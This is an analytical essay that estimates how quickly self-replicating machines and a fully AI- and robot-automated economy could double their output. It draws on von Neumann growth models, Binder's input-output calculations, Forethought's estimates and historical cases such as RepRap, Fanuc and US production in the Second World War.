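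Printing the parts takes up only some of the time RepRap needs to copy itself. RepRap's *Doubling time* gives a made-up example in which the owner takes a week to assemble a printer from a box of parts, prints two more sets and sends two complete boxes to other people. If each round took a month, the twelfth would produce 4,096 printers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011) estimated in *RepRap* that there were actually about 4,500 machines after two and a half years, an average of one doubling every two and a half months. But growth was slowing. An earlier draft of the paper had put the number at about 2,500 after a year and a half, which implies a doubling time of about 14 months over the following year.

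These numbers mainly measure how fast a hobby spread. RepRap's designers intended it to depend on people, who would assemble and maintain the printers in return for the useful things the printers made. Most owners had little reason to make more printers. According to Hackaday's *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2016), only a tiny fraction ever did, because a mass-produced printer based on RepRap cost much less than printing one and buying the remaining parts.

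Industrial robots also help to make industrial robots. The Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million plant to do this in January 1981. Freitas and Merkle report that it ran unattended for one or two shifts out of three, and that Fanuc expected 100 supervisory staff to produce about $70 million worth of robots and other equipment in the first year. At that rate, the plant would produce goods worth its own cost in under seven months. This is not a copying time, because a robot factory consists of more than robots, and the value of the goods includes any materials and components Fanuc bought. Even with help from its own robots, Fanuc expected to need five years to raise output to $300 million, a doubling time of more than two years.

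The plant lost money and eventually closed. Fanuc tried again in 1998 with a two-armed robot that assembles smaller robots, using cameras and force sensors to correct for parts that are slightly out of position. The robot works from finished parts, as in Phase A of the NASA plan.

Making parts has been easier to automate than assembling them. The American company Haas makes machine tools with its own machine tools. Around 2000 it could leave its machine shop almost unattended on the second shift, but it assembled machines only on the first. Freitas and Merkle add that in 2004 workers still did most jobs such as routing cables and fitting sensors by hand.

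Laboratory replicators can be much faster because they do even less. In the 1950s, experimenters built simple self-copying devices, each of which worked only in a specially prepared environment. Freitas and Merkle found that a later robot, made of LEGO, copied itself surprisingly fast for its size, partly because it was so simple. Its bricks, motors and electronics were supplied ready-made, much as in the NASA team's example of the robot that only inserts a fuse. The American company Zyvex patented a scheme in which robot arms assemble more robot arms. According to Freitas and Merkle, it also received a $25 million government contract in 2001 to develop prototype assemblers at microscopic scale.

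### Would smaller machines copy themselves faster?

Suppose that engineers shrink every dimension of a machine fivefold while its tools keep moving at the same speed in metres per second. Each movement now covers a fifth of the distance, so it takes a fifth of the time. The machine can handle only much smaller parts, but the copy is smaller in the same proportion. It therefore needs the same number of movements and finishes in a fifth of the time. In general, if L is the machine's length, M its mass and v the speed of its tools, then

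copying time ∝ L / v ∝ M^(1/3) / v

so a machine that is 1,000 times lighter should copy itself ten times faster.

The Autofac is an attempt to use this effect with ordinary metalworking. In *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine*, the engineer Carl Feynman describes a shed one metre across that weighs 50 kilograms and contains robot arms and machine tools at a fifth of their normal size. He starts from a full-size machine shop of 6,250 kilograms. From the prices of its machines he estimates that one machinist could build another such shop in about a year, and a professional machinist he asked agreed. Working at a fifth of the scale makes the job five times faster. Robots that never rest save another factor of four, but he doubles the time because they are clumsier than people:

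1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 1/10 year, or about five weeks

At that rate, one Autofac becomes a thousand in a year and a billion in three years. Feynman estimates that the billion Autofacs would together have about a third of the world's industrial capacity.

The machinist's year may be too short a starting point, because the price of a machine tool reflects the labour of specialised factories with equipment that a general machine shop doesn't have. Feynman tried to include such equipment, for example machines for winding motors and grinding ball bearings, but concedes that he may have overlooked some.

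The main objection to the Autofac concerns the parts it doesn't make. A copy is 92 per cent steel and 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid by weight, but the remaining 2 per cent includes all the electronics. Feynman proposes to ship these and the other non-steel parts in a "starter pack" of about a kilogram. One commenter on *It's Time for a Self-Reproducing Machine* thought he greatly underestimated how much of the work goes into these parts. Going from half a billion Autofacs to a billion would also require 500 million starter packs, or half a million tonnes, in five weeks. Unless the electronics industry could also double every five weeks, the supply of electronics would limit the Autofacs' growth.

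Another commenter pointed out that manufacturers use plastics and carbide cutting tools because they are cheaper than the steel Feynman would use instead. Elsewhere in the discussion, Feynman explained that he had simplified the design to shorten the copying time, not to cut costs, and that the products only had to be worth more than what the Autofac consumed. A third commenter described a company that had spent more than ten years trying to fully automate its production. Its robotic machining cells often ran for six hours or more without help, but some still needed frequent attention.

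Some equipment also can't shrink with the rest. Small electric motors are proportionally bulkier, and a small furnace loses heat too quickly. Feynman guesses that a steel mill has to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, which would be enough to supply 15,000 Autofacs. A system that made its own steel would therefore need thousands of Autofacs, a full-size mill and a power supply, and its doubling time would also depend on how fast it could copy the mill and the power supply.

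Molecular manufacturing, an idea the engineer Eric Drexler popularised, takes miniaturisation to its limit, with machines that build things molecule by molecule. Freitas and Merkle suggest that such replicators could copy themselves in about 1,000 seconds, so their number would grow a millionfold in 20 doublings, or about five and a half hours. (The book gives two and a half days, which seems to be an error.) The 1,000-second estimate is conservative by the simple scaling rule, which implies that an Autofac shrunk to a thousandth of a millimetre would copy itself in only three seconds.

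Freitas and Merkle thought that replication speed would decide whether anyone built replicators commercially. A large replicator that took between a month and a year to copy itself would need roughly 2 to 20 years to grow a millionfold. Its owners would have to pay skilled operators all that time and might end up with an obsolete factory. Ellery disagrees about large replicators. He argues that exponential growth in output would more than make up for the long wait, and that owners could update old machines by sending them new designs. His argument depends on his assumption that each generation takes six months.

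The trouble with the molecular estimate is that nobody has built such a machine, and the scaling rule only says how fast a small machine would be if it worked as well as a large one. To see how size and speed are actually related, Freitas and Merkle plotted 126 species and nine artificial replicators, some of which existed only on paper. The line they drew through the data is

copying time in seconds = 1.78 × 10⁷ × (mass in kilograms)^(1/4)

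Individual designs can fall far from this line. The line gives ten years for NASA's lunar factory to replicate, while the NASA team assumed one year. Small machines can also be slow, as Freitas and Merkle's own molecular assembler is. Freitas and Merkle list other factors that matter, including how many parts the replicator has, how much of its control comes from outside, and whether it starts from finished components or raw materials.

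## How fast could today's industry copy itself without human labour?

Existing industry doesn't need a seed, but it can't make the extra workers needed to run more machines. If robots and AI could do all the work, industry could copy itself in full, and several researchers estimate that it would then double in about a year.

### Two rough estimates

In 2025 Forethought made two quick calculations that assume today's machinery and plenty of AI to control it. The first compares the value that US factories add in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. Forethought gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but it must mean trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2024), which reproduces official statistics, puts the value added by US manufacturing in 2022 at $2.68 trillion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* puts the capital of hotels and other accommodation alone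 at $579 billion, so $5.4 billion is too low for all of manufacturing. If both of Forethought's figures are too small by the same factor, the ratio still holds, and factories take about two years to add value equal to that of their own capital.

Forethought takes these two years as its starting estimate of the doubling time. If new equipment went into use at once, the doubling time would be 0.693 times as long, or about 17 months. Forethought also accounts for the time it takes to build factories and the cost of labour, which the ratio leaves out. But robots could work day and night, and AI managers might make the same equipment two to four times as productive, so Forethought settles on a doubling time of about a year or less.

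The ratio is a crude measure of self-replication because a dollar of medicine counts as much as a dollar of lathes, and most of what factories make is not factory equipment. The capital figure also leaves out the mines and power stations that would have to double along with the factories.

Forethought's second estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on the manufacturer spreading the cost of its factory over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, new factories would have to pay for themselves in about one year, which would make the yearly factory cost ten times higher. Rushed construction is also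 expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human engineers and managers lower it to about one.

Forethought puts less weight on this method, and elsewhere in the same appendix gives "a few years" instead. The world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but each was a small part of industry and could draw on the rest.

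### Von Neumann's growth model

Industry would take more than five months to double even with robots that pay for themselves in five months, because the robots need furnaces, machine tools and electricity, which take longer to pay for themselves. Von Neumann showed how to find the doubling time of the whole system by counting what every industry needs from every other. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output.

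This table describes a hypothetical economy with only two sectors, machinery and metals. Each column lists what a sector must install to raise its yearly output by one unit.

| | To expand machinery | To expand metals |
|---|---|---|
| Units of machinery needed | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Units of metal needed | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose the economy makes 100 units of machinery and 132 units of metal a year. To double both, it needs

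machinery: 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 132 = 103 units

metal: 0.3 × 100 + 0.8 × 132 = 136 units

Each amount is 1.03 times what the economy makes in a year, so its payback time is 1.03 years. If new equipment starts working immediately, the growth rate λ is 1/1.03, or 0.97 per year, and the doubling time is 0.693 × 1.03 = 0.71 years, about 8.5 months.

The doubling time depends on the proportions of machinery and metal the economy makes. If it made 132 units of machinery and 100 of metal instead, doubling both would take 0.8 years' worth of machinery but 1.2 years' worth of metal. Metal would limit growth while unused machinery piled up, and an economy that kept these proportions would need ten months to double.

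In matrix form, let K be the table above and x the list of yearly outputs. Steady growth requires

x = λKx

so 1/λ is an eigenvalue of K, a number by which K multiplies some list of outputs without changing its proportions. K has two eigenvalues, 1.03 and 0.27 years, but only the larger one belongs to a list in which both outputs are positive.

Real industries also use up materials and wear out their equipment. The full equation is

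x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where A lists the inputs that each industry uses up per unit of output, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it needs in place. Whatever remains after the first two terms can go into growth. The K of the example combines all three, since K = (I − A − D)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix.

### What the US figures give

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, applied this model to US industry in his 2026 series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used statistics on equipment, wear and working hours, along with the official US input-output table for 2017, which records what each of about 400 industries buys from every other.

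The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) reports that in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. That is good evidence for the method, although the US economy changed much less between 1945 and 1950 than today's economy would if it became fully automated.

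Binder assumes that AI and robots can do every job and that technology otherwise stays as it is. Each robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of workers paid $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in six weeks. The AI runs in data centres. If matching a human brain takes 10¹⁵ calculations per second, a middle estimate in a range spanning four orders of magnitude, one server replaces more than a hundred workers and pays for itself in about a week.

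If plants run around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, and the economy reinvests all its output, it grows at 0.79 per year and doubles in about 11 months. The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds each further cost.

| What the calculation includes | Today's hours | Round-the-clock shifts | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
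| Also robots and computers | 15 months | 11 months | 7 months |
| Also costlier mining and energy | 16 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| Also construction lags | 18 months | 14 months | 9 months |
| Also consumption | 36 months | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could do maintenance faster than people but furnaces would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

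According to Binder, economies now take decades to double, even if their machinery could double much faster, because extra factories are of little use without extra workers to run them. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Once factories can make their own workers, reinvesting much more becomes worthwhile.

Robots and computers add only a month to the doubling time because they are a small part of the equipment that has to double. In Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a tenfold increase in their cost cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 per year and lengthens the doubling time from 11 to 18 months. Binder understates this effect when he writes that such an increase would make no significant difference.

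The energy row is also optimistic. Binder doubles the equipment needed for mining and for oil and gas, partly to represent a switch to renewable power. But when he models a fully electric economy directly, growth falls to 0.45 per year with solar panels and batteries and 0.50 with nuclear power, at the costs he projects for 2030. An economy without fossil fuels would therefore take 17 to 18 months to double, even before accounting for construction lags and consumption.

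Consumption has the largest effect in the table. Binder uses a standard economic model in which a planner weighs present consumption against future growth. This planner consumes nearly half of what the economy could have reinvested, and Binder doubts that real owners would consume so much. Suppose two countries of equal size could both grow at 0.8 per year, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first is more than twice as large as the second. A country that feared its rivals would therefore have a strong reason to reinvest more than this planner does.

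### How much do construction lags slow growth?

The construction lag is the delay between committing resources to new equipment and its first useful output. Suppose that all equipment has the same lag τ, and that without it the system would grow at a rate k. The equipment that enters service today comes from the output of τ years ago, when the system was smaller, so

dN/dt = k N(t − τ)

If the system grows exponentially, N(t) = N₀e^(λt). Substituting this gives

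λN₀e^(λt) = kN₀e^(λ(t − τ))

and dividing both sides by N₀e^(λt) leaves

λ = k e^(−λτ)

The growth rate λ appears on both sides because faster growth makes each month of waiting more costly. With a lag of half a year, the equation gives these values:

| Growth rate without lag, k | Growth rate with lag, λ | Doubling time without lag | Doubling time with lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.70 per year | 8.3 months | 11.8 months |
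| 10 per year | 2.65 per year | 25 days | 3.1 months |
| 100 per year | 5.72 per year | 2.5 days | 6 weeks |

Equipment that is ten times as productive makes the system grow less than four times as fast, and another tenfold improvement only a little more than doubles the growth rate. This is a problem for Forethought's projection of doubling times of hours or less, which assumes that robots will multiply twice as fast if they are twice as easy to make. That is roughly true while construction time is short compared with the doubling time. Once the two are similar, engineers also have to shorten construction to get the same speedup.

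A system can double in less time than it takes to build one factory if many factories are under construction at once, just as *E. coli* can divide in less time than it takes to copy its DNA. In the second row of the table, nearly three-quarters of all equipment is not yet in operation.

The equation treats all industry as one sector, but it agrees well with Binder's 400-sector model. If k is 0.79 and everything has a lag of half a year, the equation gives 0.59 per year and Binder's model gives 0.58.

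Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. The average lag between materials arriving and the factory opening is only about half the construction time, because materials arrive throughout construction. Binder assumes lags of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. If buildings had a lag of two years, growth would fall from 0.79 to roughly 0.48. An average can also hide a few slow items, such as advanced chip factories, that everything else depends on.

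### How long would the switch take?

The growth rates given so far are for an economy that already specialises in making more machinery. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17 per cent of output, compared with 1 per cent in the US today. Metals make up 7 per cent, compared with 0.6 per cent, and construction 20 per cent, compared with 5 per cent. Robots account for only 1.4 per cent.

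Binder starts with a simple case in which investors put a fixed share of national output into a separate automated industry, which reinvests everything it makes. If they invest 13 per cent a year, about what the US now spends on physical capital, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest 0.1 per cent, it takes about twelve. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about seven years because the industry's reinvested output soon exceeds the outside investment.

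He then models the switch with 71 sectors and a planner who chooses where to invest while keeping everyone's consumption at today's level. Whatever the planner ultimately wants, the best plan is to expand the machine-making industries first and switch to making the desired product near the end. NASA's team had the same idea for its lunar factory.

Machinery and metal production would double within months, because they are small and can draw on the rest of the economy. Electricity is the slowest of the important sectors, because it is already a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of equipment for what they produce. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double and about two more to double again. The number of robots would go from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

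Taking over existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. Much of this capital is housing, which cannot be used to make machines, and most of the rest already makes things that people need. If owners reinvested only 30 per cent of output and all construction had a one-year lag, the first doubling of electricity would take nearly seven years.

These first years matter a great deal to anyone hoping to gain a decisive advantage. A country that starts with a large machine-tool industry and spare electricity could get through them sooner, even if its rivals later reach the same growth rate. The model also assumes that investors recognise the opportunity at once and that mature automation is available from the first day. But an economy that had already built many robots and factories before full automation would need less time to switch.

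### Why would older methods grow faster?

Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but also the amount of equipment needed to make each tonne of steel. The von Neumann growth rate depends on this equipment, which the economy has to copy. Binder calculated the possible growth rate from older US tables, treating labour as free, and found that it had more than halved since 1947.

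Binder compares a steel mill of 1947 that employs fifty workers with a modern one that employs five but needs far more machinery per tonne of steel. The modern mill is the better choice when workers are expensive. But Binder estimates that robots and computers would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of today's wage. At that cost, the owner of a fast-growing industry would prefer the 1947 mill, with robots and computers doing the fifty jobs, because it needs less machinery.

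To see how much this could help, Binder let his model choose among the production methods of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only the 2017 economy can make robots and computers, and it supplies them to the others. The economies can also trade goods that have changed little, such as aluminium and electricity. An industry must use a given year's methods throughout, so a 1972 smelter needs a 1972 building. Of the 398 industries in the 2017 table, 97 make products similar enough to compare with those of at least one earlier year.

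Binder also considered changes that need no new technology. An automated company doesn't need offices, canteens or a payroll department, and removing them raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 per year, with each industry's lag included. AI managers could bring average plants closer to the best ones. Owners might also prefer cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because an economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's later output hardly matters.

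| Changes to production | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No offices or staff services | 0.88 per year | 9.5 months |
| Also older methods, for the most comparable goods only | 1.12 per year | 7.4 months |
| Also older methods for all 97 industries, better management and cheaper equipment | 1.69–1.84 per year | 4.5–4.9 months |

Binder's overall range for the growth rate is 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. Removing the offices is the safest of these changes. The savings from cheaper equipment are much less certain, because their upper limits are guesses by Claude, an AI model, rather than measurements. The comparison of old and new methods also assumes that plants in every year had as much spare capacity as those of 2017. If factories in 1947 ran closer to their limits, the model overestimates how much their methods could produce.

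The range of four to eight months includes construction lags but assumes that owners reinvest all output. If they consumed part of it, the doubling time would rise much as it did in Binder's earlier calculation, where it nearly doubled. Binder did not recalculate how resource depletion would affect the new mix of methods.

### Why do many economists expect much slower growth?

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder cites a Nobel laureate's estimate that AI will add about 1 per cent to US output over a decade, and objects that it assumes almost no improvement in AI's abilities after 2023. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, consider AI's effect on productivity uncertain and point out that some inventions, such as the light bulb, raise growth only while they spread. These economists and Binder could both be right,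 because the economists are mainly forecasting what AI will do in an economy that still depends on human workers, while Binder calculates what would happen without that dependence.

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard growth models predict accelerating growth when the workforce can grow as fast as output. It calls this strong but not conclusive evidence, because there may be bottlenecks besides labour.

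One candidate is the set of tasks that machines still can't do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, treat production as a chain of tasks in which improving most tasks helps little if a few weak links hold up the rest. They calculate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, but their machines had improved as they actually did, the businesses would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023.

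Binder replies that people who lose their jobs to machines could do the remaining tasks. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This assumes that most people can do the remaining tasks. The shortage would come much earlier if those tasks needed skills that only a few thousand specialists have. A 20-fold increase is a little over four doublings, far short of the 400-fold growth that the AI company in Forethought's example needs to overtake the rest of the world.

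The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* notes that rich countries find it hard to sustain even 3 per cent growth a year. Several East Asian economies grew by more than 10 per cent a year while they caught up with richer countries, according to one participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*. An economy growing at 10 per cent a year doubles in about seven years, which is still several times slower than Binder's automated economy. But Binder's estimate depends on manufacturing workers, which none of these economies could do.

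Governments might also prevent such growth. Binder thinks regulation would slow it but a lasting ban is unlikely, because any country that allowed automated industry would soon be much richer than the rest. This argument is weaker for the first few years, when industry is still automating and the gains are small. Permits for power stations or mines could add years to the first doubling, and a lead of two or three years may determine which country ends up ahead.

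Demand could also limit growth. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical production, so ordinary demand could absorb three or four doublings. After that, owners would need another reason to keep doubling production, such as an arms race or industry in space.

Vasco Grilo raised a broader objection when he shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. In his view, the calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees, conceding in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that the economists may be right if full automation never happens. The growth rates also depend on energy, since no economy can keep growing faster than its power sources can replace the energy used to build them.

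## How fast has industry grown in wartime?

During the Second World War, the US government paid for new factories on a vast scale and made companies switch from civilian goods to weapons, so money and permission hardly limited industrial growth. Weapons output doubled in months, but industrial output as a whole took three to four years to double, even though millions of workers had been unemployed when the war began.

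### US output from 1939 to 1944

| Product | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber, thousand tons | – | – | 8 | 22 | 232 | 753 | 5.5 months (1941–44) |
| Merchant ships, million deadweight tons | – | – | 1 | 8 | 19 | 16.5 | 6 months (1941–43) |
| All munitions, $ billion | – | – | 8.5 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 9 months (1941–43) |
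| Military aircraft | – | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 | 9 months (1940–43) |
| Machine tools, $ million | 200 | 450 | 775–840 | – | – | – | 1 year (1939–41) |
| Aluminium, million pounds | – | – | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 | 15 months (1941–43) |
| Industrial production, index | 106 | – | – | 172 | 200 | – | 3.7 years (1939–43) |
| Steel, million tons | – | – | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 | 26 years (1941–44) |

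The aircraft figures come from the Army Air Forces' *Aircraft and Equipment*. The figures for munitions, rubber, aluminium and steel come from *War Production in 1944* by Krug (1945), who chaired the War Production Board, the agency that directed US industry. According to *American Machinist*, merchant shipbuilding rose from about 1 million deadweight tons (the weight the ships can carry) in 1941 to 19 million in 1943. Subtracting the later years from Krug's total for 1942 to 1944 gives roughly 8 million for 1942.

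The machine tool figures are from two reports in *Time* magazine that disagree about 1941. *MANUFACTURING* gives $840 million and *Tooling up for 44-54?* gives $775 million. The last index value is for January 1943, when *Time* reported that industrial production was 89 per cent above its pre-war level and 16 per cent above the previous January. Gropman, in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, writes that industrial output tripled between 1939 and 1944, which implies a slightly shorter doubling time of just over three years.

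Aircraft production grew fastest at the start. It doubled in about seven months between 1940 and 1941, but at the pace of 1943 to 1944 the next doubling would have taken more than six years. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Aviation Facts and Figures 1945* (1945) lists 143 military aircraft made in January 1939, and by January 1944 factories were making twice that many every day.

### Where did the growth come from?

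Most of the growth in weapons output came from redirecting existing industry. According to Krug, war output rose from $10 billion in 1941 to $54 billion in 1944, at 1939 prices, or about 2.4 doublings. War goods rose from 9 to 40 per cent of national output, which accounts for more than two of those doublings. National output grew by only 22 per cent, less than a third of a doubling.

Consumer purchases of durable goods fell by more than 60 per cent over the same period. Many small firms at first preferred civilian work to making aircraft parts, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' official history. They changed their minds when materials for civilian goods became hard to get and the government cut civilian production. Subcontractors ended up making about 30 per cent of all airframes (aircraft without their engines and equipment) by weight.

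Idle workers made up part of the difference. Unemployment fell from 5 million in 1941 to 0.8 million in 1944, and employers lengthened the working week.

Factories also improved their methods. In 1940, skilled mechanics built each aircraft from start to finish, adjusting parts to fit. By 1944, moving assembly lines let unskilled workers do much of the job. *The Production Record* estimates that airframe output grew 45-fold by weight between those years, while floor space grew perhaps 12-fold and the workforce 16-fold. On these figures, extra floor space accounts for about two-thirds of the doublings in output, and much of that space was in factories that subcontractors already had.

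Steel output rose by only 8 per cent in three years. Steelmakers had little need to expand because the armed forces could take steel that would otherwise have gone into cars and buildings. By 1944 the military was using 55 per cent of all carbon steel.

### Machine tools

Machine tools are the lathes, milling machines and grinders that shape metal parts, including the parts of other machine tools. They are the closest thing in these records to machinery that copies itself, and they were among the first goods to run short. Krug describes the shortages that followed. As factories installed their new tools, they could use metal faster than the metal industry could produce it. When enough metal arrived, they ran short of bearings, valves and small electric motors.

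Toolmakers could not expand quickly because skilled craftsmen did much of the work, and a specialised tool could take up to two years to build. Many of the companies were small family businesses with little capital, as Time's *STATE OF BUSINESS Bottlenecks* explains. They also worried about having too much capacity once the boom ended. Time reported that several were telling customers to expect a wait of a year or more.

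In May 1941 the government official William Knudsen asked toolmakers to work three shifts a day, seven days a week. The news report *Army may send skilled men back to work* (1941) adds that he planned to ask draft boards to leave needed craftsmen in their jobs. Factories that had made printing presses and hoisting machinery began to build machine tools, according to *1941 mechanical engineering* (2013), and others supplied parts.

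Deliveries roughly quadrupled between 1939 and 1941, while the number of workers rose from 43,000 to 110,000. By the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the industry was delivering $100 million worth of tools a month. The War Production Board then asked for $166 million a month in 1942.

The industry seems to have missed that target. In December 1942 the Board announced that output was 15 times the 1939 level but that more than $1 billion of orders remained unfilled, enough for nine months' work (Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942)). That backlog implies output of about $110 million a month, only about seven times the 1939 rate. The Board must have used a different measure or starting point to arrive at 15.

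The shortage eased partly because factories stopped needing so many new tools. American Machinist dates the peak of machine tool production to 1942, two years before munitions output peaked. Government spending on war construction also peaked in 1942, and by July 1944 the Board was letting toolmakers accept civilian orders without a priority rating. In a self-replicating industry, demand for tools would not fall this way, because the industry would keep using its output to build more factories.

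The yearly doubling was also in the output of new tools, not the number in use. According to American Machinist, the US built more machine tools from 1940 to 1943 than in the previous 40 years. If most of the new tools stayed in the country, the stock at least doubled in those four years. Growth in the stock is a better measure of how fast industry was copying its own equipment, and it was several times slower than the growth in yearly deliveries.

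Even this huge stock did not prevent another shortage a few years later. After the Korean War began in 1950, small manufacturers told the US Senate's Select Committee on Small Business that they were struggling to win defence contracts because they couldn't get machine tools. Many of the new weapons required much more advanced tools than these manufacturers owned.

### Willow Run

Ford built the Willow Run plant in Michigan to mass-produce the B-24, a four-engine bomber. According to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, from The Henry Ford museum, work on the site began in March 1941, and parts of the plant started production that September while builders were still finishing the rest behind plywood partitions. The plant eventually had more than seven million square feet of floor space.

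| Year | B-24s from Willow Run | B-24s from San Diego |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 0 | 169 |
| 1942 | 24 | 1,123 |
| 1943 | 1,291 | 2,345 |
| 1944 | 3,991 | 2,450 |

The Army Air Forces' figures show that Consolidated Vultee's older San Diego plant made more B-24s than Willow Run in every year until 1944. *The Production Record* explains that Ford had trouble adapting car-making methods to aircraft and needed more help from the aircraft industry than it expected. Ford's decision to shape aluminium with hard steel dies instead of soft metal ones was among its more controversial, but The Henry Ford museum says the steel dies were more precise and lasted longer.

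By March 1944, three years after construction began, Ford's Willow Run plant was completing a B-24 bomber every 63 minutes (The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*). The Henry Ford, a museum, gives a wartime total of 8,685 bombers, while the Army Air Forces counted 6,792. The higher figure probably includes bombers that Ford shipped as sets of parts for other plants to assemble.

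The plant began production about six months after construction started, which matches the lag Binder assumed for new buildings. But the plant took far longer to become useful. If new equipment had an average lag of two years, Binder's growth rate of 0.79 per year would fall to about 0.37, and the doubling time would be 22 months.

Once a plant was running, workers learned to build aircraft with less labour. At San Diego, a B-24 bomber took 24,800 hours of work in January 1943 and 14,500 a year later. Over the same year, the hours needed to build a P-47 fighter fell from 22,200 to 9,100.

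### Liberty ships

The Liberty ship was a simple cargo ship designed to be built quickly and in large numbers. The yards that made it started up faster than Willow Run. Henry Kaiser and the Todd company built one of the first emergency yards at Richmond, California, in 1940. Workers laid the yard's first keel in April 1941 and delivered that ship, a British type that preceded the Liberty ship, in October, according to Shipbuilding History's *Kaiser Permanente No. 1*.

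The US added only 185 modern merchant ships to its fleet from 1939 through 1941 (U.S. Maritime Commission, *Report to Congress 1945*, 1945). By June 1943, 81 yards were in nearly full operation (U.S. Maritime Commission, *Report to Congress 1943*, 1943), and the Commission took delivery of 1,896 ships that year (*United States Maritime Commission*). Output then fell from 10.4 million tons in the second half of 1943 to 8.6 million in the first half of 1944 (U.S. Maritime Commission, *Report to Congress 1944*, 1944), as yards switched to the faster Victory ship and converted many vessels for military use.

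In 1943 American shipyards delivered an average of 3.4 Liberty ships a day. Each ship took about 85 days to build, so about 290 must have been under construction at any one time. Naval Gazing (2021), a blog on naval history, divides the 85 days into 35 for making the sections, 40 on the slipway and 10 for fitting out. Because workers made the sections before a ship reached the slipway, each slipway could launch more ships a year.

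Economists have often used Liberty ships as an example of learning by doing, in which workers need less time for a job because they have done it before. ATD (2005), an association for workplace trainers, reports that the first Liberty ship built at Calship, a large California yard, took 1.73 million hours of labour, and the fastest built there took 406,000. The average Liberty ship took 574,000 hours in 1943.

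Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, questions how much of the improvement came from learning. He found that rising output per worker at Calship was closely linked to more equipment per worker. It was also linked to lower quality, which he measured by the chance that a ship would develop dangerous fractures. Learning raises output without extra machinery, but if the yards needed more cranes and welding equipment to save labour, a growing self-replicating industry would have to copy those too.

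### Countries that were already at war

The US could expand its weapons output so fast partly because it started with so little. Krug compares the value of combat munitions, such as aircraft, ships, guns and ammunition, at US prices:

| Producer | 1941 | 1943 | 1944 | Doubling time, 1941–43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $4.75 billion | $39.5 billion | $43.5 billion | 8 months |
| Other Allied countries | $16.5 billion | $30 billion | $31 billion | 28 months |
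| Germany, Japan and their allies | $15.5 billion | $29 billion | $27 billion | 27 months |

Krug published these figures in June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, so those for enemy production are rough estimates. Still, the two groups that had begun to arm earlier grew at nearly the same pace, less than a third as fast as the US. They had already converted more of their industry, and some of these countries had lost factories to bombing or invasion. By 1944 the US was devoting almost a quarter of its national product to combat munitions, a slightly smaller share than Britain, the Soviet Union or Germany. Much of its rapid growth therefore came from catching up with the others in how much of its economy it used for war.

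### Does the wartime record limit how fast machines could grow?

One could take these figures as a ceiling. A rich country fighting a world war took more than three years to double its industrial output, even though it tried very hard to expand production. In early 1943 production experts hoped output would rise by perhaps another 10 per cent by midsummer and thought that was about the most industry could manage. Machine tool deliveries did double in a year, but toolmakers began with idle capacity and had help from other manufacturers. Compared with these figures, the one-year doubling that Forethought and Binder calculate for a whole automated economy looks optimistic.

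However, people were a major constraint. By 1944, Krug considered labour the only really tight resource. Airframe makers went from 59,000 workers in January 1940 to 936,000 in November 1943 (Bureau of Labor Statistics (1944)), while the armed forces were taking millions of young men. *The Production Record* cites a study that found that one of the main limits on growth was the time needed to recruit and organise managers. The five leading airframe companies had an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. If AI could manage factories and robots could do skilled work as soon as they were switched on, industry would avoid most of these delays.

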